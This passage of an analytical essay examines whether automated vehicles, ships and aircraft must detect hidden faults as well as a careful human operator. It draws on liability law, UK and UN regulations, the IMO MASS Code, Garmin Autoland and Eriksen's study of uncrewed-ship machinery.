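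Koopman and Widen accept that an automated vehicle should cause no more harm than human drivers, but they do not think this is enough. They first argue that a like-for-like comparison is difficult. A new robotaxi with the latest safety equipment, driving in good weather on city streets, would look safe compared with an average American car, which in their example is 12 years old and is sometimes driven by a drunk driver or on snowy roads. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile varies by a factor of about five with road type alone. Driving in the United States is also twice as deadly as in Canada or Australia, as Smith (2026) told a Senate committee in *Opening Statement of Professor Bryant Walker Smith*. A system could therefore be as safe as American drivers and still be much less safe than Canadian ones.

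Comparing cars with different safety equipment can hide a bad computer driver. Koopman and Widen imagine automated cars with 10% fewer deaths than average, where the whole gain comes from automatic emergency braking and the computer drives worse than a person would in the same car. They call this a *risk subsidy*. They also cite an analysis of a driver-supervised automation feature. It estimated that early users crashed 11% more often with the feature on than with it off, although their cars were still said to be much safer than the national average. This is their most important point about baselines for the question of diagnostic reasoning, because a company could remove the human's ability to find faults, add better brakes, and report an improvement.

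The reply is that the right baseline depends on the question. Waymo says it measures the effect on the roads as they are, where most people do not drive new cars. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, has also tried the harder comparison with people driving the latest generation of cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than those drivers and 92% fewer than drivers in general. Newer equipment therefore explains little of Waymo's advantage. In a later essay, *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman grants that the industry has made some progress on fair comparisons, but adds that old data can be a poor guide after a software update or a move to a new area.

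A second objection is that a better average can hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. Koopman and Widen quote a researcher who doubts that the public would accept vehicles that killed 1,000 fewer occupants and 100 more pedestrians. Waymo's figures show no such transfer. Its vehicles had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, where human drivers would have had 93, and 9 that injured cyclists, where human drivers would have had 65.

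Lost diagnostic ability could shift risk in a less visible way. In the earlier example, humans prevent 3 of the 5 accidents that equipment faults would otherwise cause per million hours. That 5 could be the average of two airlines of equal size, a careful one where faults would cause 2 accidents and a careless one where they would cause 8. If pilots at both prevent three in five, the careful airline has 4.8 accidents in total with pilots and 2.5 with automation. The careless airline has 7.2 with pilots and 8.5 with automation. The average still falls from 6 to 5.5, but the careless airline's passengers are worse off because they most needed somebody to notice faults.

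The natural fix is to require equal safety for each group separately. A 2020 European Commission report on automated vehicles, which Koopman and Widen cite, says that no category of road user should face a higher risk. This works well for pedestrians and cyclists but less well for smaller groups, partly because there is too little data and partly because the standard starts to require particular skills. For example, people aboard an aircraft with a hidden fuel leak are also a group. If the automation has to be as safe as a pilot for them, it has to deal with fuel leaks as well as a pilot would, and it can no longer make up for lacking that skill by being safer elsewhere.

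Koopman and Widen also worry about failures that strike a whole fleet at once. Because the cars run the same software, one faulty update could cause a cluster of severe crashes that earlier averages did not predict. Copies of a computer pilot also share blind spots, so if one cannot recognise a certain kind of leak, none of them can. Human crews differ, as the Virgin and Air France crews of 1997 did, so some will catch a fault that others miss.

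Their last objection concerns negligence. Suppose a computer driver halves the number of deaths but sometimes runs a red light and kills someone on a crossing. If a human driver did this, a court would not accept an otherwise excellent record as an excuse. Koopman and Widen write that saving a thousand lives does not earn anyone "a coupon for one free homicide". Koopman's later essay has a more extreme case, in which automation cuts American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all the dead are children hit on school crossings by speeding cars that ran red lights.

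Delay also kills people, which is a strong argument for the equal-safety standard. If the automation would save 30,000 lives a year, refusing it because of how the other 10,000 people would die means accepting 30,000 extra deaths. Defenders of the standard can add that approval and liability are separate. An authority could license the cars because they reduce deaths, and courts could still make the company pay for each crash that a careful driver would have avoided. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier (2025) observes that people treat a death caused by a computer driver differently from one caused by a human, but expects this to change with experience.

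Koopman would set several minimum requirements, including equal overall risk and no negligent driving, and allow a vehicle on the road once it met them all, even if it was not perfect. The disagreement is sharpest over a vehicle that meets the requirement on overall risk but fails another. The failure in his school-crossing case is shocking and easy to fix, since a manufacturer that can cut deaths by three quarters can presumably make its cars stop at red lights. The case therefore probably exaggerates how often anyone would have to choose between overall safety and the other requirements.

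Hidden faults are a harder test of this view, because nobody can fix them with a simple rule. In the invented example, 5 of the automation's 5.5 accidents begin with an equipment fault, and human operators would have prevented 3 of those 5, so investigators would keep finding accidents that a person would have stopped. The lower total would be a good reason to keep the automation in service, but the families of the dead would want to know whether a competent pilot would have found the fault, and they could not learn that from the total.

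## The view that the system must act as a reasonable operator would

After a fatal accident, a court can ask whether a competent and careful person would have prevented it. Supporters of the reasonable-operator standard want to ask the same question about each accident involving an automated system. In their view, a good overall record does not excuse a system's failure to detect a fault that such a person would have found.

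### How courts judge a single act

Most claims for accidental injury depend on negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Courts compare what the defendant did with what a reasonable person would have done in the same circumstances, and make little allowance for clumsiness or inexperience. *The Reasonable Computer* (Abbott, 2018) discusses the English case of Vaughan v Menlove (1837), in which a man's haystack caught fire and burned his neighbour's cottages. His lawyers argued that he lacked normal intelligence, but the court held him to the caution of "a man of ordinary prudence". In 1971 another English court held a learner driver to the standard of a competent motorist. *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI* (Goudkamp) points out that a learner cannot meet that standard.

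American courts sometimes use a formula from United States v. Carroll Towing Co. (1947), which Abbott also cites. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. In Carroll Towing, a barge broke loose in New York harbour and hit a tanker, whose propeller made a hole near the bottom of the barge. The attendant had gone ashore, so nobody knew about the hole, and the barge sank although tugs with pumps were nearby. The court found the owner partly at fault for having nobody aboard during working hours. An owner who had replaced the attendant with a reliable leak alarm might well have escaped blame, so the case supports a duty to notice the leak more than a duty to keep a person on the barge.

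The earlier invented example shows how this standard differs from the equal-safety standard. The automation had fewer accidents in total but failed to prevent three that human operators would have prevented. If a reasonable operator would also have prevented those three, the company is at fault for each of them, even though its total is lower.

The reasonable driver that courts imagine is also more careful than most real drivers. Goudkamp describes how judges "stretched" the standard after insurance became compulsory, until it came close to liability without fault. They did so partly out of sympathy for injured people and partly because they knew insurers would pay.

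### Widen and Koopman's computer driver

*Winning the Imitation Game* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) argues that legislatures should create a legal category called the "computer driver". An injured person could then claim that the computer driver had driven negligently, and the manufacturer would be liable. *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle* (Widen and Koopman, 2024) contains a draft statute under which a computer driver is negligent if it takes less care than a court or jury would expect of an attentive and unimpaired human in similar circumstances.

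This standard would change what the injured person has to prove. In a claim over a computer driver, the parties would argue about what a person would have done on the road, rather than whether the manufacturer designed the product defectively or misdescribed it, as in an ordinary product claim. A jury can judge a question about driving more easily. Manufacturers would keep the usual defences, such as that the victim was partly to blame. When a car hands control back to a human, the statute would also specify a short period in which that human could not legally be at fault.

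Widen and Koopman want to preserve the American arrangement in which the federal government regulates vehicle equipment and the states regulate drivers. A hidden fault can fall under both. Worn brakes are an equipment problem, but a person who keeps driving on brakes that feel wrong is a negligent driver. A computer driver that did the same would presumably be negligent too. The manufacturer could answer that its computer had no foot on the pedal to feel the fault, and a court would then have to decide whether the computer's circumstances were similar to a human driver's.

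### Abbott's reasonable computer

Abbott worries that the law discourages machines that would save lives. Courts generally hold people liable only for carelessness, but hold the supplier of a defective product liable even if the supplier was careful. He proposes that a supplier who can show that its machine is safer than a reasonable person should be liable only for negligence. At first, courts would compare the machine with a reasonable person, much as Widen and Koopman suggest. Once computers were safer than people and practical to use, courts would hold everyone, including human drivers, to the computer's standard.

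In his example, a child runs into the road 150 feet ahead of a car going 40 miles an hour. If software can stop the same model of car in about 100 feet, a human driver who hits the child is liable, no matter how good the driver's reactions were. The rule would not apply if no suitable computer existed, if the driver could not get or afford one, or if there was an overriding reason to keep a human in control.

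Abbott would compare humans and computers situation by situation. He imagines a self-driving car that is ten times safer than people in general but only half as safe on ice. A human who skids on black ice could escape liability, because the computer would probably have crashed too.

Worryingly, the same reasoning could excuse a self-driving car for missing a hidden fault that any careful motorist would have felt. Suppose self-driving cars become much safer than people overall but remain worse at noticing failing brakes. Courts would by then compare each self-driving car with other self-driving cars, so one that missed failing brakes could still count as reasonable. Abbott leaves open whether the benchmark should be the industry's customary, average or safest technology. If it were the safest, one manufacturer with good brake monitoring would raise the standard for all the others, but if it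 were the customary technology, the whole industry could share the same weakness without being negligent. Widen and Koopman's rule avoids this problem because it keeps the attentive human as a minimum.

### Rules that already use the standard

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles under which authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers and should make the roads safer overall. A draft in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) lists ten principles and requires vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent drivers. The consultation on the draft was due to close on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The government expects the full regulatory framework by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote (2026).

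Most of the ten principles concern conduct in traffic, such as obeying the law, responding to hazards and taking care around pedestrians. Respondents to an earlier call for evidence had suggested that a vehicle should also be able to detect and respond to its own faults. The department listed this among behaviours "associated with AVs only" and did not write a principle for it. Two of the principles might still cover it, since they require a vehicle to stay under control during unexpected events and to recognise the limits of its capability.

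British law already expects people to notice faults in the vehicles they drive, so it is odd to treat this as something only automated vehicles do. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, a person drives dangerously if it would be obvious to a competent and careful driver that driving the vehicle in its current state would be dangerous. The draft principles take the standard of the careful and competent driver from human law but leave out the expectation that the driver will notice faults.

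UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while a human remains available to take over. It includes a mathematical model of a competent driver. When another car starts to cut in, by moving more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. The braking then takes 0.6 seconds to reach 0.774 g. Engineers simulate the same situation with the model driver and the automated system, and if the model driver would have avoided the collision, the system should too.

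These figures make it possible to calculate what a reasonable driver would have done. At 40 miles an hour, the model driver travels 20.6 metres before braking, 10.3 metres while the braking builds up and 16.0 metres at full braking. That adds up to 46.9 metres, or about 154 feet. In Abbott's example, this driver would hit the child at roughly 9 miles an hour. (The model is for motorway traffic, so the comparison is only an illustration.)

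The model does not cover hidden faults, because its driver always has working brakes. The regulation deals with vehicle failures separately, and its examples are severe, such as a loss of electrical power or a sudden loss of tyre pressure.

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One of the two texts, Regulation 185, is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) sent it to them on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. The other text is for parties to a separate treaty, including the United States. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party decides how to bring it into national law.

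Regulation 185 requires automated systems to match or exceed the safety of "a competent and careful human driver". The regulation relies more on a company's safety management, its documented safety argument and monitoring on the road than on pass-or-fail tests, according to a meeting report in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

The accompanying guidance comes closest of these texts to requiring a machine to find hidden faults. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed explanation of Regulation 185's requirement on "faults, malfunctions, and abnormalities". Under that explanation, the requirement covers warnings from other systems, faults in the automated driving system itself, and "faults without warning signals a driver would perceive". A brake pedal that goes too far down would be an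 example of the last kind. Officials planned to adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). But GlobalAutoRegs also reports a proposal under which each manufacturer would explain how it determines what a competent and careful driver is, and no method would count as better than the others. A manufacturer might therefore have considerable influence over which faults such a driver is assumed to perceive.

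Both the British and the UN wording refer to a "level of safety", which is not quite the same as acting reasonably in every case. A company could try to prove a level of safety with fleet statistics, as under the equal-safety standard, but compared with better human drivers. The British department decided to assess behaviours instead. It expects the first fleets to be too small for reliable statistics, and members of the public in its workshops tended to describe careful driving as a set of behaviours.

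Under Rule 2 of the 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, following the other rules does not excuse a ship's owner, master or crew for neglecting a precaution required by "the ordinary practice of seamen" or by the special circumstances of the case. The quoted phrase is broad enough to cover some hidden faults. A precaution need not be a manoeuvre, so it could include testing the steering before a narrow channel or slowing down when the rudder responds sluggishly. But the regulations are about avoiding collisions, so they do not cover a fault that threatens only the engine. A designer would also have to find out what good seamen ordinarily do before turning Rule 2 into a specification.

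### A brake pedal that travels further each month

Suppose that, over several months, an ordinary car's brake pedal starts to travel 20 millimetres further before the brakes work properly. No warning lamp comes on, so this is a hidden fault.

A careful driver would probably notice that the pedal was lower or softer than before. Someone who drives the car every day might get used to the change, so a friend who borrowed the car might notice first. Once suspicious, the driver could pump the pedal, hold it down to see whether it sinks, check the brake fluid and look for wet patches near the wheels. It would be enough to conclude that the brakes were getting worse, without finding the cause, and have someone inspect them before driving any further.

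In many cars that can brake without a driver pressing the pedal, an electric motor pushes a piston, which forces fluid towards the wheels. The distance the piston moves to reach a given pressure then takes the place of pedal travel. Suppose the pedal in the ordinary car moves four times as far as its piston, and the piston is 22 millimetres across. An extra 20 millimetres of pedal travel then corresponds to 5 millimetres of piston travel, or about 1.9 cubic centimetres of fluid. Roughly that volume of trapped air would be enough to cause the extra travel.

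| Possible cause | What a driver might notice | What a system without a pedal could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Air in the fluid | Pedal feels spongy | Extra piston travel to reach the same pressure |
| Worn seals around the piston | Pedal slowly sinks under a steady foot | Piston has to keep moving to hold the pressure |
| Leak to the outside | Lower pedal, or fluid near a wheel | Fluid level falling over weeks |
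| Drum brakes out of adjustment | Long travel before the brakes bite | Extra piston travel before the pressure rises |

The system would also have to allow for temperature and normal wear. It would have to keep records for months, because no single stop would look unusual. Its evidence would be a residual, the difference between the measured piston travel and the travel that a model of healthy brakes predicts.

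The motor can also hide the fault. If the software only commands a certain pressure, the motor will push the piston a little further each month and the car will keep stopping normally until the piston has no travel left. The fuel computer on Flight 236 had a similar effect when it pumped fuel into the leaking side and delayed the imbalance advisory.

Rules about passing on warnings would not solve this. Proposed changes to a UN braking regulation, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would require vehicles to send warnings and detected faults to the automated driving system before it starts driving. But if no component measures piston travel against pressure, the vehicle would not detect the fault and so could not report it.

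In some cars, the brake pedal presses against a spring that imitates the feel of ordinary brakes while a motor operates the brakes. A human driver of such a car would feel no change as the fault developed. A strict comparison with that driver would therefore require nothing of an automated system, although the brakes would be just as dangerous.

### Which human, with what information

Applying this standard requires choosing which human to compare the system with. The British department argues that a careful and competent driver is already better than an average one, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a higher standard for lane-keeping systems, that of a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner. But a driving examiner is an expert on conduct in traffic and may know little about brakes. Whether the human drives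 for a living matters more for hidden faults, since a bus driver has to check the vehicle before a shift and many private motorists rarely check theirs.

The most sensible operator to compare the system with is the person whose job it takes over. A robotaxi would have to match a professional taxi driver, including any daily checks the driver would do, and a private self-driving car would have to match a careful owner. People's duties already change when they switch from driving a private car to driving a bus, which helps answer the possible objection that the same software would have to meet different standards in different vehicles.

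Hindsight is a more serious problem, especially with machines that record so much. After a crash, an expert who knows the brakes failed can search months of data and find a pattern that seems obvious. Whether anyone should have acted on the pattern depends on how often it appears in healthy cars. Suppose 100 cars in a fleet of a million have a dangerous brake fault and all of them show the pattern, but so does 1% of the healthy cars. About 10,100 cars then show it, and only about 1% of those are faulty. It would be unreasonable to stop them all on the motorway, but reasonable to inspect them at the depot that night. A court can reduce the effect of hindsight by asking for these figures, or by having experts judge the data without telling them which cars crashed.

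It is also unclear whether a machine with more sensors than a human should have to do more, but existing law suggests that it should. At sea, a crew must make proper use of radar if the ship has a working set. Under Britain's Road Traffic Act, a court considers both what the driver could be expected to know and what the driver actually knew. By analogy, a car that measures its brake pressure a hundred times a second would have to use that information.

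The law is much less willing to lower the standard for a driver with poor senses. Abbott cites an American case, Roberts v. Ring (1919), in which a 77-year-old driver with bad sight and hearing ran over a boy. The court held him liable because a reasonable driver could have stopped. Similarly, a manufacturer that removes the brake pedal should not be able to argue in its defense that its car cannot detect what a driver would have felt through the pedal.

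A manufacturer could complain that this arrangement penalises it for adding sensors, since every new measurement brings a duty to interpret it, and might leave out a useful sensor as a result. The human minimum limits what it can leave out, because it must still replace what a driver would have felt. Above that minimum, courts can apply the Carroll Towing formula to the decision to omit a sensor. Suppose a brake-monitoring program costs £1 per car and has a one in 100,000 chance of preventing a £1 million loss over the car's life. It would prevent an expected loss of £10, so leaving it out would be negligent. A £200 sensor with the same benefit would not be worth its cost. The formula also covers the spring-loaded pedal, because it does not depend on what the human could feel.

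Precautions also become cheaper as knowledge spreads. Before Flight 236, it would probably have been unreasonable to expect even a software designer to know that cold engine oil could mean a fuel leak. After investigators published the explanation in 2004, a designer could add the check for very little money. A human pilot flying over the Atlantic at night might still be excused for missing the connection, but the designer of an automated replacement would have had years to read the accident report.

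## The view that design and operating limits can remove the need

A diagnosis is useful only if it leads to a better action, so on the fourth view designers can often do without one. If one action is safe whatever the explanation is, a system can take it without finding the explanation.

The fuel imbalance on Flight 236 could have come from the engines burning fuel unevenly or from a leak. Opening the crossfeed valve was the right response to uneven burning but the worst response to a leak. The pilots needed to know the cause only because they were going to balance the tanks. Leaving the valve closed was safe in either case, since the aircraft could have reached Lajes with its tanks unbalanced.

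### Substitutes for a diagnosis

Redundancy is the most familiar substitute. When a ship's cooling pump stops delivering pressure, a control system can start a second pump without diagnosing the first. Simpler machinery can remove the possibility of some faults. For example, a ship driven by batteries and electric motors has no fuel pipes to leak. An added sensor can turn a hidden fault into an ordinary alarm, as Airbus's fuel-discrepancy alert does. Designers can also limit the conditions in which a system operates. An aircraft that stays below about 10,000 feet can lose cabin pressure without anyone passing out. If a robotaxi pulls over as soon as its brakes behave oddly, a mechanic can diagnose the fault later.

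Eriksen (2021), in the Danish doctoral thesis *Autonomous Ships from the Perspective of Operation and Maintenance*, tested some of these substitutes on real machinery. One case was the cooler that keeps a ship's engine oil at the right temperature. It can fail in ten ways, all of which carried a low or medium risk with a crew on board to make repairs. Without a crew, six carried a high risk on one-day voyages and eight on fourteen-day voyages. The two additional high risks came from slow leaks, which have time to drain the system on a long voyage.

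A second cooler made nine of the ten risks acceptable. The exception was an internal leak that lets cooling water into the engine oil. Switching to the spare cooler does not help, because the water already in the oil keeps damaging the engine's bearings. Eriksen therefore proposed a double-walled cooler with a gap between the walls. Either liquid would leak into the gap, where it would contaminate nothing and be easier to detect than a leak that has to be inferred from the condition of the oil.

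Eriksen had no failure data for double-walled coolers and assumed that they would make this leak improbable. Even with the design changes, the uncrewed ship's risk was never lower than the crewed ship's.

### Where redundancy stops helping

Eriksen also calculated how much spare pumps help. In records from offshore oil and gas installations, pumps had 524 critical failures in 8.67 million hours of operation. Eriksen assumed a ship that spends half the year at sea and cannot have a failed pump repaired until it reaches port. The engine stops if every pump fails, and the table gives the chance of that happening in a year.

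| Assumption | Voyage length | One pump | Two pumps | Three pumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All failures are independent | 1 day | 23% | 0.02% | Under 0.0001% |
| All failures are independent | 14 days | 23% | 0.26% | 0.002% |
| 1% of failures disable every pump | 1 day | 23% | 0.28% | 0.26% |
| 1% of failures disable every pump | 14 days | 23% | 0.53% | 0.26% |

If the pumps fail independently, adding a second one greatly reduces the risk. Shorter voyages reduce it further, because the second pump has less time to fail before someone can repair the first. With two pumps, the risk per day at sea is about a fourteenth as high on one-day voyages as on fourteen-day voyages, so tighter operating limits can partly replace a repair crew.

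But if even one failure in a hundred disables all the pumps at once, the yearly risk cannot fall below 0.26%, or about 8% over 30 years, however many pumps the owner installs. The 1% is an illustration, because Eriksen found no failure data that separated these failures from others. Eriksen cites, without endorsing, another engineer's estimate of as much as 10%, which would raise the minimum to about 2.6% a year.

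Such failures do happen. The cruise ship *Viking Sky* had three diesel generators that seemed isolated from one another. Improper operating practices and bad weather together caused all three to lose oil pressure, and the ship lost power and nearly ran aground.

This is a serious problem for the fourth view. The control system can respond to the failure of a single pump by switching to another, without anyone diagnosing the fault. But if something disables all the pumps, the system has none left to switch to, and somebody probably has to find the cause to get any of them working again. Redundancy therefore removes the need for a diagnosis mainly in the easier cases.

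### The MASS Code's scheme

IMO's MASS Code for autonomous ships relies heavily on limits and planned retreats. Suppose an uncrewed ship has two cooling pumps:

1. Both pumps work, and the ship is inside its *operating envelope*. The envelope states where the ship may sail, in what weather and traffic, and with which foreseeable faults. It might allow no more than a certain number of other ships within six nautical miles.
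2. One pump fails. The cooling system is now outside its own limits, but the ship can still operate safely within its envelope. The code calls this a *degraded state*, and the ship may carry on.
3. The second pump fails and the engine has to stop. The ship can no longer stay within its envelope, so it enters a *fallback state*, a safer state that its designers have defined in advance. Here that could mean lying at anchor, and the code says that a ship should be able to anchor autonomously or by remote command.
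4. The anchor does not hold, and the ship drifts towards rocks. It has gone beyond its fallback state, so the owner activates a *contingency plan*, such as calling a tug.

The owner must define when the ship enters a fallback state, what it does in that state and how it recovers, all of which must be testable. The fallback state must not create an intolerable risk. Depending on the risk assessment, the ship may need more than one fallback state available at any time. None of the four steps depends on knowing why the pumps failed.

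However, the code does not rely on this scheme to work without people. One clause states that operating a ship without any human interaction "has limitations" and concludes that crew or remote operators "should always be able and prepared to take over" from autonomous functions. The chapter on maintenance also calls for qualified people, on board or ashore, to monitor faults and abnormal conditions, verify their cause and correct them. Under the code, people therefore still diagnose faults, and a function that meets these clauses does not fully replace a human.

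Chapter 24, on machinery, calls for measures to detect "malfunctions or failures" and respond to them. The machinery must also support the fallback states and tolerate a lost connection to shore. But the chapter lacks the detailed performance criteria that accompany the requirements on navigation and fire. It does not specify how small a problem the ship must detect, how soon, or whether it must identify the cause.

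The code also does not define "malfunction". It defines a failure as the loss of an item's ability to do its job, and a fault as an abnormal condition that can lead to a failure. A cracked pipe that still carries enough water has a fault but has not yet failed, and it is unclear whether this counts as a malfunction. An owner could argue that the duty to detect the crack begins only when the flow drops.

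### Garmin's emergency landing system

Autoland, made by the US avionics company Garmin, lands aircraft without a pilot's help and shows how much a replacement can do with very little diagnosis. It was in over 1,700 aircraft when King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* appeared.

The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* lists three ways Emergency Autoland can activate. Someone on board can press a button. The system can detect erratic flying, steady the aircraft and take over if the pilot does not respond. It can also take over after an automatic emergency descent if the pilot does not respond.

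Autoland then takes less than a second to rank the available airports by fuel on board, runway length, weather, terrain and other criteria, according to Twin & Turbine. It flies to the best one, announces itself by radio, lowers the flaps and landing gear, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines.

It does infer some things about what is wrong. It tests its own components when the pilot switches on the avionics, and it treats a lack of response as a sign that the pilot is incapacitated. But none of its three triggers requires it to work out which piece of equipment has failed, or why.

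Garmin's Emergency Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, according to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025). A twin-engine King Air with two pilots and no passengers was climbing out of Aspen, Colorado, when it lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and the system engaged automatically. It selected an airport near Denver and repeatedly broadcast "pilot incapacitation" on the radio.

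The announcement was wrong, since both pilots were conscious. According to the operator, they left the system on because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the pressure had gone. They also could not switch off some of the system's functions and keep others. They watched it throughout and were ready to take over.

This is good evidence for the fourth view. Landing soon was a sensible response even though the system had wrongly assessed the state of the pilots and had not identified the cause of the pressure loss. When the aircraft flew on to Oklahoma City the next day, it stayed at 11,000 feet, presumably so that nobody would have to depend on the pressurisation. At least for that flight, a narrower operating envelope substituted for a diagnosis.

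Autoland still does far less than a pilot can. It is for emergencies only, and it needs a hard runway with a suitable satellite-guided approach, according to AVweb's *Garmin Announces Emergency Autoland*. It also depends on other people to keep traffic out of its way. In Colorado, the controller cleared the aircraft to land on any runway and told other pilots that the airport was closed, which an airport could not do for every arrival.

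### Faults that trigger nothing

A fallback needs a trigger, and a hidden fault sets off no alarm. If Flight 236 had carried Autoland, none of the automatic triggers would have activated it before the right engine stopped, because the pilots were awake and flying normally and the cabin was pressurised. The pilots could have pressed the Autoland button, but they thought they had a computer fault.

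Under the MASS Code, a ship in this position is in an "unsafe state", meaning that it is outside its operating envelope but not in a fallback state. The code calls for an alert if a ship leaves its envelope and cannot enter a fallback state, but the ship can give that alert only if it detects that it has left the envelope.

The standby pump in Eriksen's cooling system has the same weakness. It starts when the pressure drops below a set value. A large leak from the running pump lowers the pressure at once, so the standby pump takes over with little or no disruption. A slow leak may never lower the pressure enough to start the standby pump. The water then drains away until the engine shuts down, and the standby pump has no water to circulate.

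Eriksen also studied 481 reports of near-misses on crewed ships. People on board discovered 87% of them, and alarms or measuring points detected the rest. This probably overstates how much an uncrewed ship would miss, because its designers would fit more sensors. But it suggests that the alarms and measuring points on today's ships would be far from enough for an uncrewed one.

Designers can respond by making the triggers more cautious. Eriksen's cooling system already had a gauge for the water level in its tank. A rule to head for port when the level falls unexpectedly would catch the slow leak without any need to work out where the water was going.

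But cautious triggers produce false alarms. If a ship has 200 of them and each goes off needlessly once in ten years, the ship will make 20 unnecessary stops a year. Stopping can also be dangerous, as it would be in a busy shipping channel and as it was when a robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over.

A designer could reduce the false alarms by having the system compare readings before it acts. For example, the ship might stop only if the water level was falling and the engine was also getting warmer. This is sensible, but it is a simple form of diagnostic reasoning, which the fourth view was supposed to make unnecessary. The view works best where stopping is safe and causes little disruption, because a designer can then tolerate false alarms instead of trying to explain them.

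### Systems that cannot stop

An aircraft in flight cannot stop and wait, as a ship can by dropping anchor. Alves and colleagues argue that if there is only one pilot, the automation must "never give up". It cannot hand control back to the pilot in a crisis the way today's autopilots do, because the pilot may be busy fighting a fire in the cockpit. They use two accidents to show what this would involve.

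In 2009 ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 as it cruised over the Atlantic. At high altitude, an airliner will stall if it flies slightly too slowly, and will start to shake as it approaches the speed of sound if it flies slightly too fast. The recommended procedure without airspeed readings was to keep pitch and engine thrust constant. The pilots did not do this, and the aircraft stalled and crashed, killing everyone on board. Alves and colleagues think automation could have followed the procedure, and might even have done slightly better by using the last good air data and the aircraft's speed over the ground. But they say nobody could certify this as safe, because there is no safe way to fly at that height without airspeed data.

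In 1989 United Airlines Flight 232 lost all the hydraulics that moved its control surfaces. The pilots steered by changing the thrust of the engines on each side, and most of the people on board survived the crash landing at Sioux City. Alves and colleagues suggest that software able to adapt to a damaged aircraft could do the same, though again nobody could certify it as safe.

These accidents are strong evidence that an aircraft cannot always rely on a pre-approved fallback state, but weaker evidence that it needs diagnostic reasoning. Holding pitch and thrust constant is the right response to missing airspeed data, whatever has blocked the sensors. The crew of Flight 232 soon knew that the hydraulics had failed. Their achievement was finding a way to fly without them, which is a different skill from finding a hidden fault.

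Alves and colleagues propose lower certification requirements for these emergency modes. Air traffic controllers would treat the aircraft as if a pilot had declared an emergency, and the automation would try to land as soon as possible. Alves and colleagues also warn that companies might use the lower requirements to avoid solving difficult problems that deserve strong certification, and that the automation might enter an emergency mode unnecessarily.

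They would guard against the second danger by having an independent monitor compare the flight with a simple model of safe flying. One rule might be that the landing gear should be retracted above 5,000 feet or 250 knots, except in an emergency. The monitor would not have caught the leak on Flight 236, which was flying normally, unless it also checked the fuel sum.

Automation that can never hand over to a pilot must also be more reliable in ordinary operation. Safety analysts sometimes count a failure as critical only during a short period, such as the last few minutes before landing, because a pilot can take over the rest of the time. Without a pilot, the automation has to work for the whole flight. If the critical period was three minutes, the exposure on a ten-hour flight would be 200 times as long.

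A defender of the fourth view would rather widen the physical margins so that the aircraft never gets into such an emergency. An uncrewed airliner could cruise lower, where the gap between its minimum and maximum safe speeds is wider, although it would burn more fuel. Valves that close when a pipe breaks could keep some hydraulic fluid in the system after damage like that on Flight 232.

Wider margins work well against small faults but much less well against large ones. Three extra tons of fuel would have covered the leak on Flight 236 for six hours at its initial rate. When the leak was at its worst, with the engines burning fuel as well, an extra ton would have lasted just over three minutes. No airline could carry enough spare fuel to make such a leak harmless over an ocean, so someone or something still had to notice it.

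### An expert on shore

Another answer is to keep a human expert but move that person off the vehicle, as the MASS Code allows. The expert could be better rested than a crew member, know more about the machinery and look after several ships.

The expert would also lose many of the cues that engineers use. Eriksen looked at nine routine maintenance jobs on a cooling system like the one in the thesis. Only one, checking the level in the tank, could be done entirely from shore, and one other, testing the standby pump, could be done partly from shore. The rest needed someone on the ship, for example to look for leaks, check a pump for unusual vibration and noise, or turn a motor's shaft by hand to feel for resistance. Cameras, microphones and vibration sensors can replace some of these cues, but only where a designer has thought to put them. An engineer on board can walk over to whatever seems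 odd and often repair it.

A remote expert may not have the answer in time. Air Transat's maintenance centre had no answer for the crew of Flight 236. Experts have much longer to think when a ship can wait at anchor than when an airliner is running out of fuel, provided that the ship's systems have detected something that needs their attention.

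## Whether the set of reasonable human behaviours can be written down

To build a machine that reasons as well as a competent operator, someone must first specify what that operator would work out, from which readings, and how soon. Engineers have several methods for finding this out. Most are good at identifying what operators do once they know what is wrong, but much worse at identifying how they work that out.

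### Asking operators

A task analysis breaks a job into steps and records what starts each step, what information it needs and what it produces. Cognitive work analysis, a related method, maps the constraints on the work instead of fixing one sequence of steps. Alves and colleagues used it in their study for NASA, which covered cruise, approach and emergency landing. They interviewed one consulting pilot, whose experience was on two-pilot corporate jets.

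They found that pilots can often describe their actions clearly, but describe what triggers them less clearly. Some tasks begin with an alert or a call from air traffic control, and others with the pilots' "sense that something is wrong". In one scenario, a tube in the system that measures airspeed and altitude clogs. The pilots' first action is "monitor instruments; discover fault", with no further detail about the diagnosis, and their second is to perform the checklist.

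Alves and colleagues then wrote sample requirements for an automated pilot. One, on monitoring instruments, is precise. Over a crowded area, the system must alert the crew if the aircraft is no more than 1,000 feet above the tallest obstacle within 2,000 feet. Another, on monitoring systems, lists the conditions for a stable approach but ends the list with an ellipsis. The conditions it does give are that the aircraft is set up for landing, its airspeed is between a reference speed and 20 knots above it, and it is descending at no more than 1,000 feet a minute.

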